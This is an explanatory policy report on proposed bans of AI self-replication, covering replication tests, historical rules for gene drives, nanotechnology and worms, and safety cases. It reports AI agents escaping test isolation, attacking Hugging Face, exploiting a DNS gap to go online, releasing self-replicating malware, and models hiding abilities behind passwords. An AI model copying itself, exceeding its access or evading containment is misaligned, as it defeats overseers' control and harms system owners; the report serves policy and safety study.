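| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 | 33% of 48 | 27% of 59 |

Claude improved sharply over nine months, but neither it nor GPT copied itself. Their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family instead. The study's highest score therefore measures how well a strong model can spread a weaker one, and the copy would not have the strong model's skill. The Qwen models did copy their own weights, though less reliably.

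Some of the copies made further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Air and colleagues then stopped it. They had prepared every target with a single, fairly easy weakness and no defences, and each target had a chip powerful enough to run the model. They had also directed each copy to its next target.

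Such a chain grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before someone removes it. At a success rate of 33%, each copy would have to attack more than three suitable servers on average. Nobody knows how many servers on the real internet are both that badly protected and that powerful.

The third step, paying for computers, matters less if the model takes over other people's. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus from the University of Toronto and other institutions that runs its AI model on the chips of the computers it infects. A replicator like this doesn't pay for computers, but it depends on the owners not noticing that it is using their expensive hardware.

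Cheap hardware is easier to find. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), working for Anthropic, looked at household devices, which are often badly secured. They found that a model with nine billion parameters could get an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from Z.ai, completed the whole process in a simplified test. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

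华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* reports that in the GLM-5.2 test, the model had to spread an eight-billion-parameter model to eight machines on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. Giving copies notes on their predecessors' problems raised the installation success rate from 45% to as much as 84%. As in the Claude runs, though, a strong model was spreading a weaker one. The researchers had also removed some of the security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

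| Step | What tests have shown | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain its weights | Qwen models copied their own | The files were on a machine the agent already controlled |
| Find computers | Qwen, Claude and GPT agents broke into servers | Researchers had prepared easy targets |
| Pay for them | The Toronto prototype avoids payment by using hijacked chips | It needs victims with suitable hardware |
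| Avoid removal | RepliBench tests persistence as a separate skill | Air and colleagues' targets had no defences |
| Spread | Qwen3.6-27B made three successive copies; GLM-5.2 spread another model to eight machines | Researchers supplied the targets |

The evidence is weakest for the fourth step. If a copy survives for three hours on an undefended server, we still know almost nothing about whether it could survive a security team looking for it.

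### The Hugging Face incident

According to OpenAI's technical report, a swarm of its agents likely attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring software worked.

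According to those findings, OpenAI itself had started the agents, which broke out of their test environment and worked together. The findings include no case of a model sending its weights to an outside machine and running there, so the incident is not a known case of self-replication in the strict sense. The broader definition, which includes scaffolds, might cover the "self-migrating" control software that the agents reportedly used on public cloud services. That depends on how much of an agent the software contained and whether it left working copies behind when it moved.

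The incident was one of several. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and two developers all published accounts that month of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people during tests. The institute alone recorded 19 such events in ten test runs.

Later that summer Anthropic published an experiment in which three copies of Claude had conflicting instructions for rewriting the same software. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, they released self-replicating malware against one another. The model did not copy itself, so a rule that only forbids an AI from copying itself would not cover this case, even though victims would still have to remove a spreading program.

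### Whether escape is the right thing to fear

Many security experts think copying is easy and that the main obstacles are getting enough resources and evading detection. One expert interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs so much hardware. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would also look suspicious. At one gigabit per second, 250 gigabytes takes a little over half an hour to transfer, which gives an alert security team time to notice but may be quick enough to go unnoticed on a neglected server.

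One reply is that a model doesn't have to be huge to copy itself. Qwen3.6-27B fits on a single chip and copied itself more often than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B. A replicator can also avoid sending its weights between machines. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent, without being prompted to, identified the model as publicly available and had the target download it.

Small replicators are weak. 华尔街见闻 reports that Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 cheap television boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token reply takes about 43 minutes. If such a model took control of two million devices, it could run about 133,000 copies, but their combined computing power would equal only about 40 H100 chips. That is less than half the computing power at which a data centre would reach ControlAI's proposed licensing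 threshold. A network of this kind could commit a lot of fraud, but it would be poorly suited to building superintelligence.

It would also take time to grow. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. If each doubling took three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become about 131,000 after 51 days. Defenders would have much longer to respond than they do with fast conventional malware, though they would have no central server to shut down.

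Criminals already control hijacked devices on this scale. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million Android devices. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. But an AI could work out how to use a device its makers had never seen, which would be new. At present, the smaller and easier to hide a model is, the less capable it is of catastrophic harm. This gives some protection, which will weaken if small models keep improving.

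Another objection is that a dangerous AI has little reason to leave its developer's data centre, where it has the best chips, fast connections and often access to valuable systems. Discussing a May 2026 METR report on rogue deployments inside AI companies, Wiblin explains that a model might start one because developers train models to solve problems aggressively by whatever means they can find, and extra computing power is useful for almost any problem. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without first escaping with their weights.

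This objection is largely right about where the first serious harm may occur. But a developer can still turn off a model running in its own data centre. It has to notice the problem first, and OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Once it knew, it could act against them, which it couldn't have done on its own against copies on hacked servers in a dozen countries. A ban on replication therefore does little to prevent the first harm, which depends on containment, but it can make that harm much easier to stop.

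The third objection is that the red line can produce false alarms. The Fudan researchers announced in 2024 that AI had crossed it, and no catastrophe followed. If every laboratory demonstration counts as a crossing, governments will learn to ignore crossings. Governments may also punish researchers who test for the danger, while companies that never run the test have nothing to report.

Supporters of the red line can answer that they would rather discover this ability in a test than in an emergency. The rise in Claude's success rate from 6% to 81% is useful because the copies ran on machines that the researchers controlled. A high score on easy targets gives a developer good reason to guard its weights better and limit its agents' access to outside computers. An emergency would be a copy running without authorization, particularly one that its developer can't shut down. A rule can treat controlled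 tests and unauthorized copies differently, although most published red lines don't.

Open models are a harder problem for supporters of the ban, because anyone can already download every system that copied its own weights in Air and colleagues' tests, and no future rule will recall those files. Refusals stopped more than half of the Qwen3.5-122B runs, but a criminal can remove them from the model. Zhou and Freeman recommend making computers harder to break into and preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay". For small models, security updates for television boxes may do more good than a red line. The ban still has a chance of working for the most capable closed models, because their weights are in a few places and their developers can still keep them there.

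## Earlier restrictions on technologies that copy themselves

People wrote rules for molecular machines, engineered genes and computer worms long before anyone proposed banning self-copying AI. All three could in principle spread without further human help. Some of the rules restrict what designers may build, some restrict release, and some punish people for entering computers without permission. The results of these rules are hard to compare, partly because the molecular machines were never built.

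### Molecular machines that nobody has built

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. An escaped assembler that could feed on ordinary matter might keep multiplying, a danger that became known as "grey goo". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the discussion of safeguards from Drexler's book to guidelines published by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded.

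The main rule in the Foresight Institute's version of June 2000 was that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". This restricted an ability, but only the ability to copy outside a controlled setting. A replicator that could work only in a sealed laboratory would have been acceptable. Foresight suggested several ways to build the limit into the machine itself:

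- It could need an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature.
- It could depend on a broadcast from its operator in order to replicate.
- It could stop working on a date fixed in advance.
- Encryption could scramble its design after any copying error, so that replicators could not evolve.

Under the guidelines, replicators would also have to leave an audit trail. The guidelines were voluntary, though, and no outsider checked whether anyone followed them. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, asked professionals, companies and governments to score their own compliance from 0 to 5. He thought professional ethics and "soft law" prevented unsafe practices at least as well as binding law, but he expected later versions of the guidelines to become specific enough for legal enforcement, perhaps with random inspections.

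The participants did not endorse a treaty. They worried that a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. That is a serious problem if a single escaped replicator could do enormous damage, but voluntary guidelines have the same problem to at least the same degree, because the same people could ignore them without breaking any law.

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix offered a better reason to expect compliance when they argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that nobody needed free-living replicators. Jacobstein defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery to build another like itself and the instructions for doing so. A factory can keep the machinery and the instructions separate. Its tiny tools, fixed in place, make small parts, and larger tools join them into products, which can include the parts of another factory.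 If every factory built another each week, one factory would become 1,024 in ten weeks. But a single tool removed from a factory would be as inert, in Jacobstein's comparison, as a light bulb out of its socket.

Drexler (2004) wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, in *Times Higher Education*, that systems that don't replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient than those that do. If he was right, a manufacturer would have chosen the safe design even without a rule. He also complained that fear of grey goo had distracted people from more serious questions about nanotechnology.

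Nobody has built either the assemblers or the factories, and prominent chemists doubted that assemblers were possible, so the absence of grey goo doesn't show whether the guidelines worked. Foresight's designers could describe safe replicators in detail because no company yet had products, customers or habits that the rules would disrupt. Even so, Jacobstein reports that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation made it hard to get the guidelines accepted.

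### How a gene drive spreads

Gene drives exist, but so far only in laboratories. An animal usually has two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and each of its offspring is equally likely to inherit either copy. A gene drive makes the offspring more likely to inherit one copy than the other.

The most common modern design uses CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. Suppose a mosquito has one copy of the drive and one ordinary copy of the gene. In the cells that produce its eggs or sperm, the tool cuts the ordinary copy, and the cell repairs the cut using the drive as a template. The cell then has two copies of the drive. If this works 90% of the time, 95 of every 100 offspring inherit the drive. Fifty would have inherited it anyway, and the copying adds 45 of the other 50.

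Let q be the drive's share of all copies of the gene in the population, and c the proportion of ordinary copies that it converts. If the insects mate at random and the drive doesn't harm them, its share in the next generation is

q + c × q × (1 − q)

With c = 0, the gene is an ordinary one and its share stays the same. With c = 0.9 and a starting share of 10%, its share rises to nearly 100% within a few generations.

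| Generation | Ordinary gene | Gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 2 | 10% | 31% |
| 3 | 10% | 51% |
| 4 | 10% | 73% |
| 5 | 10% | 91% |
| 6 | 10% | 98% |

Starting a gene drive in 1% of a population instead of 10% delays its takeover by only about four generations, so even a small accidental release could matter. Real drives spread less smoothly because some make their carriers less fertile, and because a cell sometimes repairs the cut badly, which leaves a sequence that the drive no longer recognises. Insects with that sequence are resistant, and their descendants can stop the drive from spreading.

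Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria by reducing mosquito numbers or making mosquitoes unable to transmit the disease. Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization figures in UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*. If the technology worked, a permanent ban could therefore result in many preventable deaths.

### Control over release

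*Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found too little evidence to support releasing gene-drive organisms, but said the possible benefits justified laboratory research and highly controlled field trials. It recommended testing in phases, from laboratory work to field research to a staged release, followed by monitoring. Testing in phases is harder for a gene drive than for a drug, because a field trial can't easily be kept small if a few escaped insects could start the sequence in the table.

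Internationally, the main forum is the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty. Its members had discussed synthetic biology for years and noted in 2016 that their earlier statements could also apply to gene drives, according to Legal Planet (2018), a blog on environmental law. In November 2018 they adopted conditions for release. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology*, they called on governments to take a precautionary approach and "only consider" introducing gene-drive organisms into the environment when:

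- Scientists have assessed the risks of that particular case.
- Measures are in place to avoid or minimise harm.
- Where appropriate, someone has sought or obtained the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

The conditions cover experimental releases as well as commercial ones. They don't forbid scientists from building a drive in a laboratory, although a separate paragraph asks governments to limit and monitor harm from organisms in contained use.

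Supporters and opponents of the technology both presented the decision as favouring their side. Down To Earth reported that a campaigner from ETC Group said it let local communities "step on the brakes on this exterminator technology". Guy Kastler of the farmers' movement La Via Campesina was less satisfied, saying in a press release quoted by Intellectual Property Watch (2018) that the UN should have adopted a clear moratorium. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research (2024), which supports the research, has since described the decision as "cautious but supportive". All three readings are possible because the members set conditions without saying how good a risk assessment has to be.

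Later negotiations didn't produce a stricter rule. Third World Network, a group critical of the technology, reports that strong opposition at the Convention's 2024 conference defeated proposals for deeper assessment of topics that experts thought might need precautionary action. The experts had examined gene drives, insects with self-limiting genes, and vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals. Governments welcomed new guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives, but Target Malaria, which develops gene-drive mosquitoes, notes that the guidance is voluntary.

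A moratorium came closest to passing outside the Convention on Biological Diversity. In October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which include governments and campaign groups, narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered organisms into the wild. They chose case-by-case decisions instead, according to Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026). By then, the Convention's talks were largely about sharing money, training and technology. *Synthetic biology* (2026), the Convention's draft decision of August 2026, left open whether to adopt a plan for this sharing or only take note of it. The Convention's members adopted a decision on synthetic biology that October, along with one on assessing the risks of modified organisms, as Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* reports.

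The Convention has no laboratory inspectors, and the United States, where much of the research takes place, has never joined. National authorities check compliance and can be strict. Burkina Faso suspended Target Malaria's work in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety and scientific sovereignty, although the project maintained that it had obeyed national law since 2012. Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030. UA.News reports that nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito.

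That is a better record than the nanotechnology guidelines have, since people can build gene drives. But it is hard to tell how much the rules contributed, because developers also had to make the technology work, win over local communities and avoid a scandal that could have ended their funding.

### Genes that fade out

Some engineers design modified organisms so that the added gene does not spread permanently. Oxitec has released male mosquitoes carrying a gene that kills their female offspring before adulthood unless they receive an antidote in the laboratory. Male offspring survive and pass the gene to half their offspring. If 20% of the males in one generation carry a single copy of the gene, 10% of the next generation's males will carry it, then 5%, and fewer than 1% after five generations. The company must keep releasing insects to maintain the gene, which makes the method expensive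 over a large area but allows people to end the experiment by stopping the releases.

Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a "daisy-chain" drive, which spreads further before it fades. The drive has separate parts: part C helps part B spread, and part B helps part A, which contains the useful change. Nothing helps part C, so it becomes rarer, and part B and then part A lose their advantage. The group warned that a rare rearrangement of the DNA could let one part help itself spread, which would make a temporary drive permanent. Designers can make that less likely by avoiding similar sequences in different parts, but the limit on the drive's spread still needs testing over many generations.

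### The Morris worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between machines over a network. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one onto the early internet. He wanted to demonstrate weak security, not destroy data, and he tried to keep the worm from overloading computers by having it check whether a machine already had a copy before installing itself.

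Morris realised that an administrator could defeat this check by making a clean machine report that it was already infected, so he had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. But copies contacted the same machines far more often than he expected, and a computer contacted 700 times would end up with about a hundred extra copies. He had also designed the worm to die when a machine shut down, which would have limited its numbers enough if reinfection had been slower. Thousands of computers slowed or crashed. When Morris and a friend sent out instructions for removing the worm, the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

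A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The statute covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that prosecutors also had to prove he intended the damage, but the court held that intent to gain unauthorised access was enough.

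Morris also pointed out that he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. But the worm had exploited a flaw in an email program, among other weaknesses, and the court held that this was unrelated to the program's intended use, so his permission to send email did not cover breaking into the computer that delivered it. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

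Congress later rewrote the offence so that the penalty depends on whether the damage was intentional, reckless or neither. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control that access and lacks the consent of someone who is. A separate offence covers unauthorised acts by a person who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about doing so. The intent need not concern any particular computer, which makes the offence suitable for worms, because their authors rarely know which computers they will reach. A later amendment also made it a crime to make or supply a tool for such offences.

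Police enforce these laws by investigating after the damage is done, and they often fail to find the author. Nobody inspects programmers for compliance. In 2003 the Slammer worm took about ten minutes to infect most of the computers vulnerable to it, which was too fast for any legal order to help. Prosecution also requires a suitable law where the author lives. In 2000 prosecutors in the Philippines dropped the case against the suspected author of the ILOVEYOU worm, which had spread around the world by email, because the country had no such law when the worm was released.

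### Worms with good intentions

Some people have argued that a worm could do good by carrying repairs to machines whose owners neglect them. Welchia, a worm that appeared in August 2003, was designed to do this. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as a harmful worm called Blaster, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's repair and then scanned for more machines. It was programmed to remove itself the following year. But the scanning produced so much traffic that it disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and a US Navy network.

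Under the reasoning in Morris's case, Welchia's helpful purpose would not have excused its author, because the author intended to enter other people's computers. This is sensible, since a worm's author can't know which machines run a hospital device that shouldn't restart, and the owner has no chance to warn the author.

A worm can also cause harm when its creators have permission to run it. Before the internet, John Shoch and Jon Hupp at Xerox built worms that used idle office computers for large calculations, with the company's approval. One night a copy became corrupted, and by morning about a hundred machines had crashed. Machines that were restarted soon crashed again. The researchers stopped the worm with a special message they had built in to halt every copy. Morris's removal instructions failed partly because people at each site had to receive, read and act on them separately.

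In 2021 a US court gave the FBI a warrant to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers without the owners' consent. The FBI chose the servers in advance, and its software didn't spread.

### What these rules offer a ban on self-copying AI

| Technology | What the rule restricts | Who made it | How anyone checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular replicators | The ability to copy in the wild | A nonprofit and invited experts | Self-assessment | No such machine exists |
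| Gene drives | Release, including experimental release | Parties to a UN treaty | National authorities | No release so far |
| Computer worms | Unauthorised access and damage; in Britain also some tools | National legislatures | Police, after the event | Some convictions, many more worms |

Authorisation is the concept in these laws that applies best to AI replication. The British definition depends on who is entitled to control access to the computer, and a replication rule needs the same test for the machines where a copy runs. Under *United States v. Morris*, a good motive is no excuse, and permission for one use doesn't cover every other use. An agent with an ordinary account on a cloud service would not be authorised to exploit a flaw there and install its weights, even if the extra computers were for medical research.

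But these laws apply only to people who meant to gain access, and with AI there may be no such person. If nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers in July 2026, a prosecutor following the reasoning that convicted Morris would have no obvious defendant. A law on AI replication would need to require the operator to contain the system, much as many countries hold a keeper responsible if a tiger escapes. The penalty could depend on the operator's precautions.

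The gene-drive rules show how to apply such a duty before anything goes wrong. They treat an experimental release as a release. Under the same approach, an AI developer who gives an agent hacking tools in a test connected to the internet would have to meet the conditions for deployment, even if the developer calls the test an evaluation. Testing in phases could also work, starting on an isolated network and adding outside connections only after the results justify them. The results would be less reliable than those from a mosquito cage, because some AI models might behave better when they recognise a test.

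Built-in limits also have close equivalents for AI. An agent that calls a hosted model for every decision already depends on a kind of broadcast, which the host can end. Developers could also encrypt a model's weights so that they run only on approved chips, which would serve the same purpose as the artificial vitamin. An approved stop message that acts directly on every copy would be like the one at Xerox. None of this works on open-weight models, because anyone with the unencrypted file can run it without these limits.

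The biggest legal difference is that AI is copied in the ordinary course of business. Gene drive releases are rare, so a government can consider each proposal separately. AI companies start and stop instances all day, so case-by-case review would be possible only for unusual events, such as moving a frontier model's weights to a new operator. Drexler and Phoenix's argument about manufacturing still applies, because AI companies need many copies but don't need any that can keep running without them.

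Unlike these earlier technologies, an AI agent may look for a way around the limit on its copying. A gene drive that meets a resistant sequence stops converting it, and Morris's worm kept following his one-in-seven rule even as the network failed. An agent could edit a counter that limits its copies, search for an unencrypted version of its weights, or persuade an employee to renew its access. Jacobstein wanted to defend against rogue replicators with an "immune system" of controlled ones, but admitted that an attacker might turn it against its owners. AI copies used for defense could also decide on their own to turn against their owners, so any limit on them would have to run on machines that they can't change.

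## Requiring developers to state and demonstrate bounds

Unlike the bans on self-improvement and self-copying, the bounds requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer.

### Two meanings of "unbounded"

ControlAI's brief for Britain would prohibit any AI system for which "a robust safety case cannot be made regarding capabilities of concern". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. ControlAI's brief for other countries would prohibit systems "for which there are no safety cases". The difference matters to small developers. The international wording would ban a spelling checker whose maker never wrote a safety case, whereas the British wording would allow it because someone could easily write one.

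Some AI safety researchers instead call a system unbounded if nobody can justify an upper limit on its capabilities that rules out a catastrophe. They prefer AI such as AlphaFold, which is very strong in one field (predicting the shapes of proteins) and weak in others.

The two definitions differ because ControlAI's is about the evidence for a system's safety and the researchers' is about the system itself. For example, an AI might be able to bring down a power grid even though its developer has excellent evidence that it never would. This AI could pass ControlAI's test, since the group's international brief requires only an argument that the AI "won't use" its dangerous capabilities. It would fail the researchers' test because it is already capable of causing a catastrophe.

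ControlAI's definition is easier to apply, because a regulator can check a safety case for flaws. But the result depends on how strong the evidence must be, and neither brief defines "robust".

### Four kinds of bound

A developer can limit the tasks a system can do, the places and tools it can reach, the time and resources it can use, or the effects it can have.

| Bound on | Example | Evidence that could support it | Main weakness |
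|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A model can't write working attack software | Checks of the training data; tests by experts who also retrain the model to bring out hidden skills | Failing a test doesn't prove inability |
| Places and tools | An agent can reach one company's code and no network | Inspection of the network; attempts to break out | The network may have a flaw that nobody has found |
| Time and resources | An agent stops after eight hours or $200 of computing | Timers and spending limits that the agent can't edit | Some attacks take only minutes |
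| Effects | A pump never delivers more than a safe dose | A mechanical stop, simulations or a mathematical proof | The simulation or proof may leave out part of the world |

Limits on access, time and money are the easiest to demonstrate, because engineers already know how to inspect networks and test timers. But a single gap can defeat them. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training on 20 September 2026 exploited a gap in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A bound on the places an AI can reach therefore depends partly on a bound on the tasks it can do, because an AI that is bad at hacking is much easier to confine.

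### How to build a safety case

Safety cases are common in industries where an accident can kill many people. Britain began to require them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why developing or deploying a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

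The developer starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "this model will not help anyone make a weapon when our staff use it". The developer then splits that claim into smaller ones, gives an argument for each, and supports each argument with evidence. *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for advanced AI, arranges the claims in a tree, so a reviewer can see which larger claims fail if a smaller one is wrong.

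Suppose a company has a model that designs new proteins for laundry detergent. A person describes the job the protein should do, and the model returns a chain of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The company might make three claims:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't hack, copy itself or do AI research | It can only return chains of the 20 letters that stand for amino acids | Inspection of the software that rejects any other output, and of the computer, which has no network connection |
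| It can't make a protein without a person | Someone has to order the protein from a laboratory | A check that the model has no access to the ordering system |
| It won't help anyone make a toxin | Only approved staff can use it, and screening software blocks designs that resemble known toxins | Access records, and tests of the screening with disguised toxins |

The first two claims are about as secure as claims about software can be, and they don't depend on any goals the model may have. The third is much weaker. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins got past the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. After an update, the software still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work. A toxin unlike any known one would be even harder to catch.

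A narrow model can therefore be dangerous in its own field. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy for developers whose models are behind the frontier, treats a model as safe from catastrophic risk only if, among other conditions, the developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data. The detergent model fails that condition because it is deliberately trained on such data, and METR notes that biological design tools may need additional evaluation. The company would have to limit the model to a few trusted users, and publishing the weights would invalidate the safety case.

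### The same exercise for a coding agent

Now suppose the company sells a general coding agent. The main claim might be that, when customers use the agent on their own software, it won't attack other people's computers, copy itself elsewhere or start AI research that nobody approved. *Safety Cases* describes four kinds of argument the company could use.

The simplest argument is inability, which means that the system couldn't cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. This worked for most of the detergent model's safety case, but a good coding agent can find faults in unfamiliar code, which is also how hackers find ways in. Mint reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra could discover new security flaws and develop attacks on secure systems without a person guiding each step, if given suitable tools and access. OpenAI therefore can't argue that the model is unable to hack.

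A control argument accepts that the agent could do harm and relies on safeguards to stop it. This argument is most convincing while the agent is in a sealed environment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. But customers want an agent that can install software, read documentation and work in their own systems. OpenAI says alignment and controls on the wider system become more important as models gain access. OpenAI therefore depends more on a model's good behaviour when the model could do more damage.

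A trustworthiness argument says that the agent could do harm but wouldn't. OpenAI has some evidence for this. After the attack on Hugging Face, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. But the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install. Those attacks were simulated, and the two tests measured behaviour in different situations. Still, a company that reported only its own test would have given a regulator a very misleading picture.

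The last kind of argument is deference, in which the company relies on the judgement of a trusted AI adviser. But the company would first need a safety case for the adviser, and if the adviser is another general-purpose model, the company has the same problem.

### Why tests can't prove that an ability is absent

A test can show that a model has an ability, because one success is enough. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the tester may have used the wrong prompt, or the model may have recognised the test and held back.

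A model that completes 1,000 independent trials without a violation could still have a true violation rate of about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 trials about one time in twenty. At a million tasks a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 violations a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a violation. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and no developer knows in advance everything that customers will ask for.

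Testers are more likely to find a hidden ability if they retrain the model. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples of the hidden task was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. If a model still can't do a task after that kind of training, the claim that it lacks the ability is stronger, but testers have shown only that the methods they tried didn't work.

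Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argues that no team of testers can discover everything internet users will find after release, so developers should assume that others can get further than they did and set their thresholds accordingly. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* adds that dangerous capabilities may appear only under complex real-world conditions. A new tool or scaffold can also give an old model new abilities, as the Darwin Gödel Machine showed.

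Developers can still support some claims that a system is unable to do something. The detergent model has no way to send an email, so nobody needs to test whether it can. Such claims are harder to support when a system can write any text, run code and use tools its developer has never seen.

### Operating conditions for self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars have a similar problem. They can't test every road in every kind of weather, so they specify an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. In 2023, California authorised Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot system only on certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour. Heavy rain, construction zones and city streets were outside the domain. If the car approaches a limit, it alerts the driver to take over, and it brakes to a stop if the driver doesn't respond.

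Mercedes therefore had to show that its car was safe within the domain, could tell when it was about to leave the domain, and could stop safely if it did, but not that it could drive safely in Manhattan in a snowstorm.

A coding agent could have a domain too. It might be allowed to work on one company's code for up to eight hours, with no network access and a budget of $200, and to make only reversible changes. A developer could give good evidence for most of those limits. Software outside the agent's control would stop it from leaving the domain without permission.

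The comparison with cars is less helpful for working out what developers would have to do. A car can detect rain and measure its own speed, but no sensor can detect whether a request to find faults in a program comes from its owner or an attacker. An agent may also search for ways out of its domain, which a car doesn't do, so the agent's boundary needs to withstand deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

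### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, calls for proof instead of ever more tests. The approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. The proof may limit the probability of harm instead of guaranteeing that harm will never occur.

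A simplified waterworks shows how this could work. Let x be the chlorine in a tank, in milligrams per litre, and suppose the specification says x must never exceed 4. In the world model, 80% of the chlorine remains after an hour and the AI adds a dose u:

next x = 0.8x + u

If the verifier accepts only doses of up to 0.8, a tank that starts at or below 4 can never exceed 4, because 0.8 × 4 + 0.8 = 4. The proof covers every later hour and holds for any AI, however clever or badly intentioned, as long as it can act only through the dose.

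The proof doesn't guarantee safety if the world model is wrong. If cold weather slows the chemistry so that 90% of the chlorine remains each hour, the same dose can gradually push the level towards 8, twice the limit. People would then be drinking water with too much chlorine, even though the mathematics was correct. A real system would therefore need to measure the tank and switch to a safe backup if the readings didn't match the model.

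*Safety first* quotes a plan by Dalrymple (also known as davidad) to specify the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps "a handful of bounded constructive tasks like supplying clean water", rather than everything people value. This makes the specification more manageable because harm is easier to define than a good life.

Critics doubt that a specification can be both achievable and sufficient outside such simple cases. An AI that talks to people will influence what they think, and nobody has a formula that separates good advice from manipulation. Nobody has a reliable mathematical model of the internet and its billions of users, either. If the verifier rejects every action whose effects are uncertain, the AI may be able to do almost nothing.

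Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep another AI agent within agreed limits for a given application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) sets the goal of a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme, with better performance and robustness than existing operations. That would be valuable for a power grid or a factory, but it would fall far short of showing that a general coding agent can be kept within limits.

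AI has since become much better at mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a set of extremely difficult problems. Finding proofs may therefore come to take little work, which would help with the easiest part of the waterworks example. Engineers would still have to find out how fast chlorine disappears in winter. For general-purpose AI, progress in world models and specifications would matter most, and the obstacles there are much the same as in 2024.

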